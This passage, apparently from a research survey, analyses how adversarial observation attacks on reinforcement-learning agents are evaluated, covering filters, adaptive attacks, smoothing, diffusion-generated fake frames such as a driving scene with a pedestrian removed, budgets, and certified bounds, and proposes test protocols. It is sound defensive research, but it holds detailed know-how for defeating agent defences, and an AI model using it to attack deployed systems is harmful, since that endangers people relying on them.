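| Agent | Attack | No filter | Temporal smoothing | Median smoothing | Feature squeezing | Outlier clipping | Detector |
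|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.794 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| | PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.847 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| | JSMA | 0.920 | 0.885 | 0.886 | 0.431 | −0.499 | −2.027 |
| LunarLander, SAC | FGSM | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.968 | 0.387 | −0.862 | −0.633 |
| | PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.656 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| | JSMA | 0.802 | 0.837 | 0.819 | 0.285 | −0.851 | −0.737 |
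| Highway, SAC | PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Without a filter, FGSM is the strongest attack on the DQN lander and PGD is by far the strongest on the SAC lander. An evaluator who ran only FGSM would have concluded that the SAC agent was nearly immune.

With the detector in place, the DQN lander scores about −2 whichever attack is used, so the detector itself must be causing most of the drop in score. One possible reason is that the spacecraft keeps moving while the detector repeats an old reading, which could cause the detector to flag the next readings too. The problem with feature squeezing is simpler, because rounding itself distorts the readings. If readings run from −1 to 1, the 16 levels are 0.133 apart, so rounding can shift a reading by up to 0.067, more than the largest attack budget.

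Temporal smoothing gives mixed results, although Mohan and colleagues conclude that it performs consistently well. It recovers about 40% of the score the SAC lander loses under PGD. But it raises the DQN lander's lowest score by only 0.012, reported without error bars, and it nearly halves the score of the SAC driver, which none of the attacks harmed. Averaging three readings introduces a one-step lag, which may be enough to disrupt a policy trained on current readings.

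We can learn little about robustness from two of the six agents. The PPO driver scores 1.000 under every attack with every filter in the table, including the filters that severely impair the SAC driver. It probably acts the same way whatever it observes. The PPO lander scores between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack without a filter, but Mohan and colleagues warn that this agent performs close to a random baseline, so small perturbations can improve its return.

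### Gradients through the policy only

In the paper, an attack receives the observation, the policy, and a context object containing the budget, the step number and the random seed. It doesn't receive the filter. The gradient comes from a loss defined on the policy, and the documentation for version 0.0.2 of RoAd-RL describes the same interface. The built-in attacks therefore compute each perturbation as if it went straight to the policy, and the filter alters it afterwards.

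This can make a filter look much better than it is. Suppose the filter averages the last three readings, the attacker can shift each reading by 0.1, and the agent makes a harmful move whenever its input is off by more than 0.05. Without the filter, +0.1 and −0.1 work equally well, so an attack computed on the policy alone might alternate between them, and the filter would then reduce the error to about 0.03. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the whole defence, would keep the same sign, so the filtered input would still be off by 0.1.

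| Step | Shift, filter ignored | Error after averaging | Shift, adaptive attack | Error after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | 0.033 | +0.1 | 0.033 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.067 |
| 3 | +0.1 | 0.033 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.033 | +0.1 | 0.1 |

The filter stops the alternating attack completely but only delays the adaptive one by a step.

Computing the gradient through the filter is only part of the solution. The policy's input is

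$$\hat o_t=\tfrac13\sum_{i=0}^{2}\big(o_{t-i}+\delta_{t-i}\big),$$

so the slope with respect to $\delta_t$ is one third of the policy's slope at $\hat o_t$. FGSM and PGD use only the sign, so the factor of a third changes nothing. The attacker gains by measuring the slope at the input the policy actually receives. But $\delta_t$ also stays in the average for two more steps, and a stronger attacker would choose it for its effect on all three. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning could discover this if it trained against the filter and policy together. It would need to know the last two perturbed readings as well as the current state, because the filter gives the victim a memory.

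RoAd-RL users could test an adaptive attack by writing a custom policy that includes the filter and turning off the separate filter. Repeating the temporal-smoothing tests this way would take 10,800 episodes, less than a tenth of the original benchmark. The findings about harmful filters would still hold, because the strongest adaptive attack can't leave an agent with more reward than an attack that ignores the filter. However, the SAC lander's improvement from 0.590 to 0.752 might disappear.

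### How image classification learned this

Many researchers defending image classifiers made the same mistake. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all of which claimed white-box security without a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper gives techniques for getting around them.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three causes. Gradients are "shattered" when some operation makes them missing or wrong, "stochastic" when the defence is random, and "exploding or vanishing" when the defence repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as input. An attacker who computes gradients through RoAd-RL's filters will meet the first two. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can apply it when running the network but skip it when computing the gradient.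 For random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation. SecML-Torch's tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients* covers combining this technique with PGD.

Adaptive attacks then became the accepted standard, but many were poorly done. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

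According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong sign of hidden gradients is that attacks without access to the network succeed while attacks with full access fail. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that the five usual signs don't cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist and still score well because its gradients are hidden.

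### Smoothed agents under an adapted attack

Randomized smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to an observation many times and combines the agent's responses. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, built a smoothed Atari agent called S-DQN. A denoising network $D$ cleans each noisy copy of the frame, the Q-network votes for an action, and the agent takes the one with the most votes:

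$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[\arg\max_{a'}Q\big(D(s+\eta),a'\big)=a\Big].$$

Earlier tests of smoothed agents had used ordinary PGD, which leaves out the noise. The adapted version, S-PGD, adds fresh noise and passes the result through the denoiser before computing each gradient. These scores are averaged over five episodes at a budget of 0.05.

| Agent and attack | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
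|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN, no attack | 20.4 | 34.0 | 47,480 |
| S-DQN, ordinary PGD | 19.4 | 32.0 | 17,740 |
| S-DQN, S-PGD | 18.4 | 6.6 | 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN, PGD | −21.0 | 21.0 | 620 |

S-DQN beats RADIAL-DQN in all three games under ordinary PGD but falls behind in two under S-PGD. The RoadRunner gap is small, but it is wider under PA-AD, where RADIAL-DQN scores 3,560 and S-DQN scores 0 with both the original and the adapted version of the attack. RADIAL-DQN's score of 21 on Freeway may be another case of an agent locked into a fixed behaviour.

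The paper's main claim holds under the stronger attack. An S-DQN agent built on RADIAL-DQN scores 20.8, 32.0 and 13,020 under S-PGD, higher than RADIAL-DQN in every game. But S-PGD uses only one draw of noise per step, and averaging over more draws might make the attack stronger.

Smoothing also comes with a certificate, but it covers much smaller perturbations than these. The agent's action can't change while the perturbation's L2 norm stays below

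$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\tilde Q(s,a_1)\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(\tilde Q(s,a_2)\big)\Big),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two actions with the most votes and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With the 100 noise samples and 95% confidence that Sun, Gao and Weng use, $R$ can't exceed about 0.12 on Pong, even if the vote is unanimous. Changing every pixel of a single 84 × 84 frame by 0.05 gives a norm of 4.2.

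Adapting the attack made little difference to smoothed PPO agents. Sun, Gao and Weng tested four attacks on Walker2d and Hopper, computing each with and without the smoothing noise, and the adapted version produced a lower return in only two of eight cases. An evaluator can't know in advance whether adapting the attack will matter.

### When the adaptive attack is weaker

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, tested a filter on simulated robots against attackers that knew about it and attackers that did not. A detector network learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations and flags any observation it reproduces badly. A denoiser network then estimates the true observation. The filter worked very well against attackers unaware of it, raising one Walker2d agent's return under a learned attacker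 from 187 to 4,772.

For the adaptive tests, Xiong and colleagues treated the denoiser and policy as one network and added a term to the attack's loss that rewards evading detection. They also trained the learned attackers with the filter in place. The adaptive attack lowered the agent's return in 16 of 40 comparisons, by up to 28%, but raised it in 23, by up to 63%. The 63% rise brought a Hopper agent's return to about 3,600, slightly above its return of 3,506 without an attack.

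An attacker who knows about the filter can still use the old perturbations, so if the agent's return is higher under the adaptive attack, the adaptive search failed to find perturbations as damaging as the old ones. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the filter's randomness and the difficulty of fooling the detector and the policy at once. Reporting the lower of the two returns in each case would give a better estimate of the worst case, but the true worst case could still be far lower.

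The choice of attack also affects the comparison between the filter and agents trained against learned attackers. The filter's worst score is higher on five of ten agents, but that score comes from attacks that ignore the filter. The agents trained against learned attackers had no filter, so they faced the same attacks at full strength.

Newer filters use diffusion models, trained to remove noise step by step. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that some earlier attacks can't get past them. This result leaves the filters' robustness in doubt unless those attacks took the diffusion model into account.

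### The case for and against a standard suite

Image classification has a standard test suite, AutoAttack, which is a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. *RobustBench* (2020) uses it for a public ranking and offers more than 80 robust models for download. The shared code, fixed settings and public weights would carry over easily to reinforcement learning.

AutoAttack's scoring would not carry over to reinforcement learning. It counts an image as a failure if any of its attacks changes a correct label, but a changed action doesn't reliably show how much an agent was harmed. The attacks also can't be combined frame by frame without replaying the game, because each one leads the agent into different situations. A direct copy of AutoAttack would be good at finding action changes but could badly overestimate the worst-case return.

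A standard suite would still remove ambiguities, such as a step size without a unit, and could rule out fragile agents with little effort. In image classification, a fixed suite has usually been a better test than the one a defence's inventors designed. According to *RobustBench*, a large study found that AutoAttack, which is a fixed suite, improved on almost all of the robustness evaluations in the original publications.

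The main danger is that researchers will tune their methods to the suite. Some of the BankHeist agents that Wu and Vorobeychik trained on RI-FGSM would have scored well on a suite containing only that attack, although PGD-30 defeated them. To limit this, RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit adaptive evaluations, especially where AutoAttack flags a suspicious score.

A suite can also be too strong to separate weak models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used FGSM and PGD instead of AutoAttack because AutoAttack reduced nearly all ordinary classifiers to below 10% accuracy. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that simple detectors catch almost all of AutoAttack's perturbations at the usual budget of 8/255. That is a fair point about realism, but AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection, so the result is weak evidence about attackers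 who do.

RoAd-RL's current suite is much weaker than AutoAttack. All three of its attacks depend on the policy's gradients and target the current action. Mohan and colleagues plan to add black-box attacks, which would help when those gradients are flat. But with the present interface, these attacks would still query the policy without its filter.

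## A fair adversary setting for comparing methods across papers

Two papers can use the same attack code and still test different agents, set different budgets, or average the results differently. The five evaluations in the table differ in all three ways.

| Evaluation | Victims | Attacks | Budget | Episodes per score | Source of compared agents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues, 2021 | DQN and A3C, four Atari games | PGD-10, plus GWC | 1 to 5/255 per pixel | 20 | Attacked directly, except RS-DQN (scores copied from its paper) | Mean for each attack |
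| Qiaoben and colleagues, 2021 | A2C and DQN, Atari | FGSM and PGD-10, four losses each | L2 limit | 5 | None (the study compares attacks) | Mean for each attack |
| Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022 | 108 DQN agents, four Atari games | PGD-30, RI-FGSM with one start or up to 1,000 | 5 to 25/255 per pixel | 20 | Released SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN weights | Lowest mean of up to four attacks |
| Mohan and colleagues, 2026 | DQN, PPO and SAC, two simple tasks | FGSM, PGD-10, JSMA | 0 to 0.05 | 120 at each budget | Same agents with and without each filter | Area under the return curve |
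| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | PPO, three robot tasks | 2,328 trained attackers | 0.05 to 0.15, normalised | 1,000 | All eight methods retrained | Lowest interquartile mean of three attack types |

Scores in different rows cannot be compared directly. To make them comparable, researchers need to agree on what the attacker may change, which agents to attack, how hard to attack them and how to combine the results.

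### What the budget measures

The same budget of 0.05 can allow very different perturbations, even within one study. Mohan and colleagues limit the change to each input value separately for agents with discrete actions, such as DQN, but limit the L2 norm of the whole perturbation for agents with continuous actions, such as SAC. On Highway, which has 25 readings, the attacker can shift every reading of the DQN driver by 0.05, for an L2 norm of 0.25. Against the SAC driver, the norm can't exceed 0.05, or 0.01 per reading if the attacker spreads the change evenly. None of the attacks harmed the SAC driver, but they were allowed only a fifth of the L2 norm possible against the DQN driver. The tighter limit doesn't weaken the finding that the SAC lander lost a lot of reward under PGD.

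Scaling causes a similar problem in robot control, where studies usually measure ε in standard deviations of each reading. If each agent scales its inputs with statistics from its own training, the same ε allows different physical changes. Suppose a joint's speed had a standard deviation of 2 radians per second during one agent's training and 1 during another's. At ε = 0.05, the attacker could misreport that speed by 0.1 radians per second for the first agent and 0.05 for the second. Using one set of statistics for all agents would fix this.

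Atari agents receive four screens at a time, so each screen reaches the network at four successive steps. An attacker who can perturb the whole input may alter the same screen differently at each step, while one who tampers with the camera can alter each screen only once. A paper should specify which attacker it assumes, along with the norm, the units of ε and of the step size, the valid range of each input, and the steps at which the attacker can act.

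### Choosing a budget at which the task can still be done

If two observations differ by at most 2ε in every entry, the attacker can show the agent their midpoint in both situations. If the situations require different actions, no policy that relies only on the current observation can be right in both. At ε = 25/255, the attacker can do this only if the two screens differ by at most 50 brightness levels at every pixel, so a ball that differs from the background by more than 50 levels remains visible.

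Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some attacks make a task unsolvable for any policy. In their example, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge. The agent can recover on open ground even if an attacker removes almost all the information from its observations, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, even with unlimited training. If another route is only slightly worse, a robust agent should take it. If the bridge is the only way, the attack defeats every agent, and an agent in training learns nothing from it.

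They propose training against attacks that always leave part of the reward within reach. An attack ξ is α-reward-preserving for state $s$ and action $a$ if

$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(Q^*_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

Each $Q^*$ is the value of the best policy for one of three cases: attack ξ, the strongest permitted attack, and no attack. If the best policy earns 10 without an attack and −10 under the strongest one, some policy must still be able to earn at least −4 under an attack with α = 0.3.

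The choice of α also affects how cautious the trained agent becomes. Suppose crossing a bridge is worth 10 without an attack and 0 under the strongest one, while a detour is worth 8 without an attack and 6 under the strongest. If each attack does as much damage as the definition allows, the bridge is worth 10α and the detour 6 + 2α, so the agent prefers the detour whenever α is below 0.75. In a grid-world example from Schott and colleagues, where the attacker interferes with movement, ordinary worst-case planning avoids the path to the goal, while planning with α = 0.3 reaches the goal.

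This is a good argument for limiting the adversary during training, but not in the final test, because a real attacker has no reason to leave the task solvable. It still matters for choosing test budgets, because if no policy can do well at some budget, every method scores near the bottom and the test can't rank them.

Nobody can compute these best-policy values for an Atari game, but a single good agent can show that the task is solvable under a given set of attacks. On Pong at 25/255, one of Wu and Vorobeychik's agents scores 21 under all four of their attacks, so RADIAL-DQN's −21 is a failure of the agent. This is less clear on RoadRunner at 15/255, because the best score depends heavily on attacks close to the one used in training.

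Evaluators should choose several budgets before they see any results, including the one each method was designed for and at least one larger. Most of the robust agents may keep their full score if evaluators test only a small budget, while a method designed for 1/255 may look worthless if they test only a large one.

### An attack that leaves the ε-ball

The ε-ball, the set of inputs within ε of the true one, excludes many changes that would look plausible to a person. In November 2025, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* introduced SHIFT, an attack that is not confined to this set. It generates a new frame with a diffusion model, which the attacker has trained on ordinary play to produce a likely next frame from the last four frames and actions. The attacker also knows the victim's policy and its defences.

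SHIFT uses two gradients to steer its model as it turns noise into a frame. One lowers $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$, as Robust Sarsa does. The other keeps the frame realistic by lowering the error of an autoencoder, a network that reproduces ordinary frames well and unusual ones badly. In AirSim, a driving simulator, SHIFT can produce a clean view of a crossing with the pedestrian missing.

SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, so the frames stay close to the real scene. SHIFT-I generates each frame from its earlier false frames, so the agent sees an imaginary but consistent game. The table lists average returns over ten runs with the attack active at every step. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN scores 21.0 on Pong, 34.1 on Freeway and 40.3 on AirSim.

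| Agent | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

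The defences DP-DQN and DMBP, which use diffusion models to clean up the observation, help against SHIFT-O on AirSim. No agent in the table withstands SHIFT-I there, and every defence fails on Pong. The damage to the defended agents is harder to measure in the other two games, because the main results give an unattacked score only for the ordinary DQN. On Freeway, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN still score about 20 points, but that may be close to what an agent would score by always moving up.

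The paper attributes SHIFT's advantage to its ability to change the meaning of an image. Against DP-DQN on Freeway, PGD leaves a return of 30.0 at 1/255 and 29.0 at 15/255, compared with 10.6 for SHIFT-I. But PGD changes fewer of the agent's actions at the larger budget (3.2%) than at the smaller one (3.5%), even though every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 15/255. This suggests that PGD searched poorly against that defence. Some of SHIFT's lead may therefore come from a better search, including its use of a loss tied to the victim's future reward.

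The evidence that SHIFT is stealthy also needs an independent check. Its frames have an autoencoder error of about 1, against 3.45 or more for the pixel-level attacks, but SHIFT lowers an autoencoder's error as it generates each frame. The attack's frequency is also easy to misread. At a frequency of 25%, the agent still sees generated frames at the other 75% of steps, but these are made without the gradient that lowers its reward. On Freeway, SHIFT-I reduces the ordinary DQN to 6.2 at 25%, compared with 12.2 at 100%.

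Scores under SHIFT belong in a separate column from scores under ε-limited attacks. SHIFT does more damage the harder the attacker pushes the generator away from realistic frames. For a fair comparison, evaluators would need to use the same diffusion model and settings against every victim. They could also discard any frame that an independent detector flags, with the detector set to flag, say, 1% of ordinary frames.

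### Same weights or equal retraining

Attacking the same saved weights ensures that two papers test the same agent. A score copied from another paper may come from a different agent as well as a different attack. In the RADIAL comparison, the RS-DQN score was copied, and both the attack and the underlying agent were weaker.

Released weights are only one example of what a training method produces, so a claim about the method requires several newly trained agents. The methods being compared must have the same number of training steps, the same number of settings tried and the same rule for choosing among the results. Otherwise, one method may win because it had 66 training runs and the other had one. Each competing method must also include all its original components. WocaR-RL collapsed on Walker2d when Andam and colleagues trained it without the extra penalty used in the original work.

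Adding training runs may take less compute than adding attackers. Andam and colleagues report that training an agent took 2.2 to 3.2 hours, while attacking it took 1,382 CPU-hours. The training times are elapsed hours, but even if training kept 64 processor cores busy, 3.2 hours would be about 205 CPU-hours.

Researchers should also select agents using different attacks, or at least different attackers and episodes, from those in the final test, so that selection doesn't inflate the final scores.

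### How hard to attack

Each row below compares two scores for one agent, from a narrower attack and from one that meets the requirement.

| Requirement | Agent | Narrower attack | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the number of steps until the return stops falling | RADIAL-DQN, Pong, 5/255 | 21 (PGD-10) | −17.7 (PGD-30) |
| Add random starts | BCL-RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner, 15/255 | 41,045 (PGD-30) | 6,350 (Multi-T) |
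| Add a loss tied to the return | Ordinary PPO, Walker2d | 4,469 (action difference) | 914 (Robust Sarsa) |
| Train an attacker against the victim | Ordinary PPO, HalfCheetah | 3,821 (action difference) | −128 (SA-RL) |
| Attack the whole defence | S-DQN, RoadRunner | 17,740 (ordinary PGD) | 0 (S-PGD) |
| Include an attack not used in training | AT-DQN-15/255, BankHeist | 771 (RI-FGSM) | 1 (PGD-30) |

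In the RADIAL-DQN row, the step size may have changed along with the number of steps, so evaluators should fix the step size before adding steps. From a random start, ten steps of ε/4 are enough to cross the whole range. The evaluator can then keep doubling the number of steps at the same step size, and stop when two doublings in a row do not lower the return by more than sampling noise.

A learned attacker needs its own tuning for each victim, because a learning rate that works against one agent may fail against another. Equal effort across methods means trying the same number of settings for each and training every attacker for the same number of steps. If one method faced 200 attackers and another faced 20, the first would tend to get the lower score even if the two were equally robust.

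The one good reason to break this rule is to make a new method's win more convincing, which researchers can do by attacking their own agents harder than the baselines. Extra effort against the baselines alone makes a win less convincing.

Some checks take very little effort. If an agent's score rises as the attack budget grows, this suggests that the attack's search failed. Running an agent that always takes the same action shows how much reward the game gives without any response to observations. Evaluators can also test an attack at a budget large enough that any agent that depends on its observations should fail. If the return barely changes, the attack is probably broken.

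### Which attacker does an average describe?

Suppose attack A leaves an agent with returns of 0 and 20 in two episodes, while attack B leaves it with 20 and 0. The agent averages 10 under each attack, so its worst-across-attacks score is 10. Taking the lower return in each episode instead gives an average of 0.

The 10 applies to an attacker who has to use one method for every episode, and the 0 to one who knows before each episode which method will work. The second attacker is realistic if the game, the agent and the attacks are all deterministic and both attacks were run from the same starting states. Anyone with a copy of the game could then try both methods in advance.

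If luck decides an episode's outcome, a return of 0 is not evidence that an attack worked. Suppose every episode returns 0 or 20 with equal probability, whatever the attacker does. The expected return is 10, but the lower of two runs averages 5 and the lowest of ten averages 0.02. Evaluators should therefore report the lowest average return of any attack as the main score, and use the minimum across attacks for each episode only when they can replay identical episodes.

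The area under the return curve in RoAd-RL describes an odder attacker, one who picks a budget at random between 0 and 0.05.

The lowest average score across several attacks is biased downward, because the attack that looks strongest often looks that way partly by chance. If the attacks are independent and equally strong, the lowest average is expected to be about one standard error below the true value for four attacks and about 3.5 standard errors below for 2,328. In Wu and Vorobeychik's RoadRunner tests, one standard error is roughly 1,000 points for some agents.

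Andam and colleagues run each attacker for 1,000 episodes, which reduces the bias from taking the lowest score. On Walker2d, RaC-Radial's returns under Robust Sarsa have a standard deviation of 2,002, so the standard error of a 1,000-episode average is about 63. If all 2,328 attackers were equally strong and had the same spread, the lowest score would be about 220 points too low. Real attackers differ in strength, so the bias is probably much smaller, but RaC-Radial's lead over the next method is only 200 points. The bias is larger for agents with erratic returns, so correcting it would probably widen the lead in this case.

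Evaluators can avoid selection bias by using one set of episodes to select the strongest attack, then running that attack on fresh episodes and reporting only the new average. Another 1,000 episodes would add almost no compute to the 2.3 million already run for one method and task.

### Limits from both sides

A fresh average under the strongest attack tested doesn't show how much further a better attack might lower the agent's performance. A certified lower limit bounds that drop because it holds for every permitted attack. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) computes such limits for agents that add random noise to each observation before acting.

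The noise blurs the difference between an attacked observation and a clean one. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker shifts the observation by an L2 distance of ε, the probability of any later event can change by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.38. Suppose returns always lie between 0 and 100 and the noisy agent averages 80 without an attack. The attacker can then lower the average by at most 38 points, so it stays at about 42 or higher.

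Li and colleagues use a more general version of this calculation. They consider every distribution of episodes close enough to the unattacked one and find the worst by solving an optimisation problem with two unknowns. They need only episodes sampled without an attack, and they allow for sampling error so that the limit holds with 99% confidence.

Their main interest is a risk-averse score that gives more weight to bad episodes:

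$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta R}\big],\qquad \beta<0,$$

where $R$ is the return. For returns of 0 and 20 with equal probability and β = −0.1, the score is about 5.7, against an average of 10. It can never exceed the average, so a lower limit on this score is also a lower limit on the average return. (Their pseudocode applies the exponential at every time step instead of once to the total. This is probably a slip, but anyone reusing it should check.)

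The experiments covered LunarLander, balancing a pole and deciding when to repair a machine. Training for a moderately risk-averse score generally raised the certified limits, especially at large budgets, but too much risk aversion lowered them again. In the machine problem, risk-averse agents repair earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change their decision.

These limits aren't directly comparable with the usual attack scores, because their budget covers the whole episode, whereas the usual attacks get a new budget at every step. The smallest non-zero budget in the tests by Mohan and colleagues is 0.005. LunarLander has eight readings, so shifting each by that amount for 300 steps adds up to an L2 norm of 0.245. With σ = 0.05, the formula then gives 0.986, which leaves almost nothing of the guarantee.

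The derivation also assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work, including a 2021 proof that an attacker facing this kind of noise can do as well by using the whole budget at the start. Where that proof doesn't apply, the certificate covers only attacks on the first observation. The certificate also applies only to the noisy agent, which may perform worse than the original.

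When the attacker gets a new budget at every step, certified bounds on the network's output can sometimes determine the agent's worst-case reward exactly. For the SA-DQN agent that Oikarinen and colleagues tested on Pong with a budget of 1/255, the upper and lower limits on that reward are both 21 in the tested episodes.

When the two limits differ, evaluators should report both. Suppose one agent's worst case lies between 12 and 18 and another's between 5 and 10 (invented numbers). The first agent is more robust, whatever attacks anyone invents later within the same threat model. If its range were 6 to 18, the two ranges would overlap and would not show which agent is more robust. Both limits must refer to the same agent, starting states and perturbation set.

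### A minimal protocol and a fuller one

For Atari agents, a group with one graphics card could do the following:

1. Train three agents per method with equal effort. Write down the perturbation set and three budgets before attacking anything.
2. Measure each agent's return without an attack, and the return of an agent that always takes the same action.
3. Run the attacks below for 20 episodes each, computing every gradient through the full defence.
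4. Run the strongest attack again on 50 fresh episodes and report that average, its standard error and the results for all three agents.

| Attack | Gradients per frame |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 |
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/4 from the true frame, cross-entropy loss | 10 |
| The same from 3 random starts | 30 |
| The same from 3 random starts, with a loss that lowers the expected Q-value | 30 |
| RI-FGSM from 20 random starts, keeping the action with the lowest Q-value | 20 |
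| The stronger of the two random-start PGD attacks, with 20 steps | 60 |
| Total | 151 |

With 2,000 frames per episode, the suite needs about 6 million gradients for one agent at one budget, and the fresh episodes need up to 6 million more. Three agents at three budgets need at most about 109 million gradients, which would take about three hours at 10,000 gradients per second, an assumed rate for a small network with several episodes running at once. Running 20 episodes of RI-FGSM (Multi-T) with 1,000 starts would need 40 million gradients for just one agent at one budget. If training used PGD, testing with RI-FGSM provides some check against a different attack, as does testing with PGD if training used RI-FGSM.

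For small robot-control agents, even a minimal test should include learned attackers. At the rates Andam and colleagues report, twelve Robust Sarsa and twelve SA-RL attackers would take about 10 CPU-hours per agent, or 31 for three agents. Twelve settings of each attack may not include the best one, but they would probably have been enough to expose agents as fragile as the plain WocaR-RL agents in that study.

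A fuller Atari protocol would use five agents per method and these attacks:

- PGD with 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps from five random starts, for each of three losses: cross-entropy, expected Q-value and the two-stage loss (2,250 gradients per frame).
- RI-FGSM (Multi-T) with 1,000 starts (1,000 gradients per frame).
- A learned attack such as PA-AD, trained against each agent together with its defence.

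The first two items need about 1.95 billion gradients for five agents at three budgets, or 54 hours at the same assumed rate. The two-stage loss also requires training one harmful policy per game. The learned attack may well need the most compute, though the amount depends on the game. Certified bounds should accompany the attack scores wherever the bounds are tight enough to be useful.

In robot control, the fuller protocol would train 48 Robust Sarsa attackers per agent, and 48 each of SA-RL and PA-AD with both PPO and SAC. If SAC-trained attackers take as long to train as PPO-trained ones, this requires about 132 CPU-hours per agent, or 660 for five agents, roughly half of what Andam and colleagues used for one. If SAC takes three times as long, the total for five agents is about 1,230 CPU-hours, still less than Andam and colleagues used for one. The number 48 is a guess, so evaluators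 should plot the lowest score against the number of attackers and train more if the score is still falling at 48.

Under either protocol, researchers should release the agents' weights, the attack code and the return from every episode. Others can then add a stronger attack without retraining the agents and calculate whichever average fits the attacker they are worried about.
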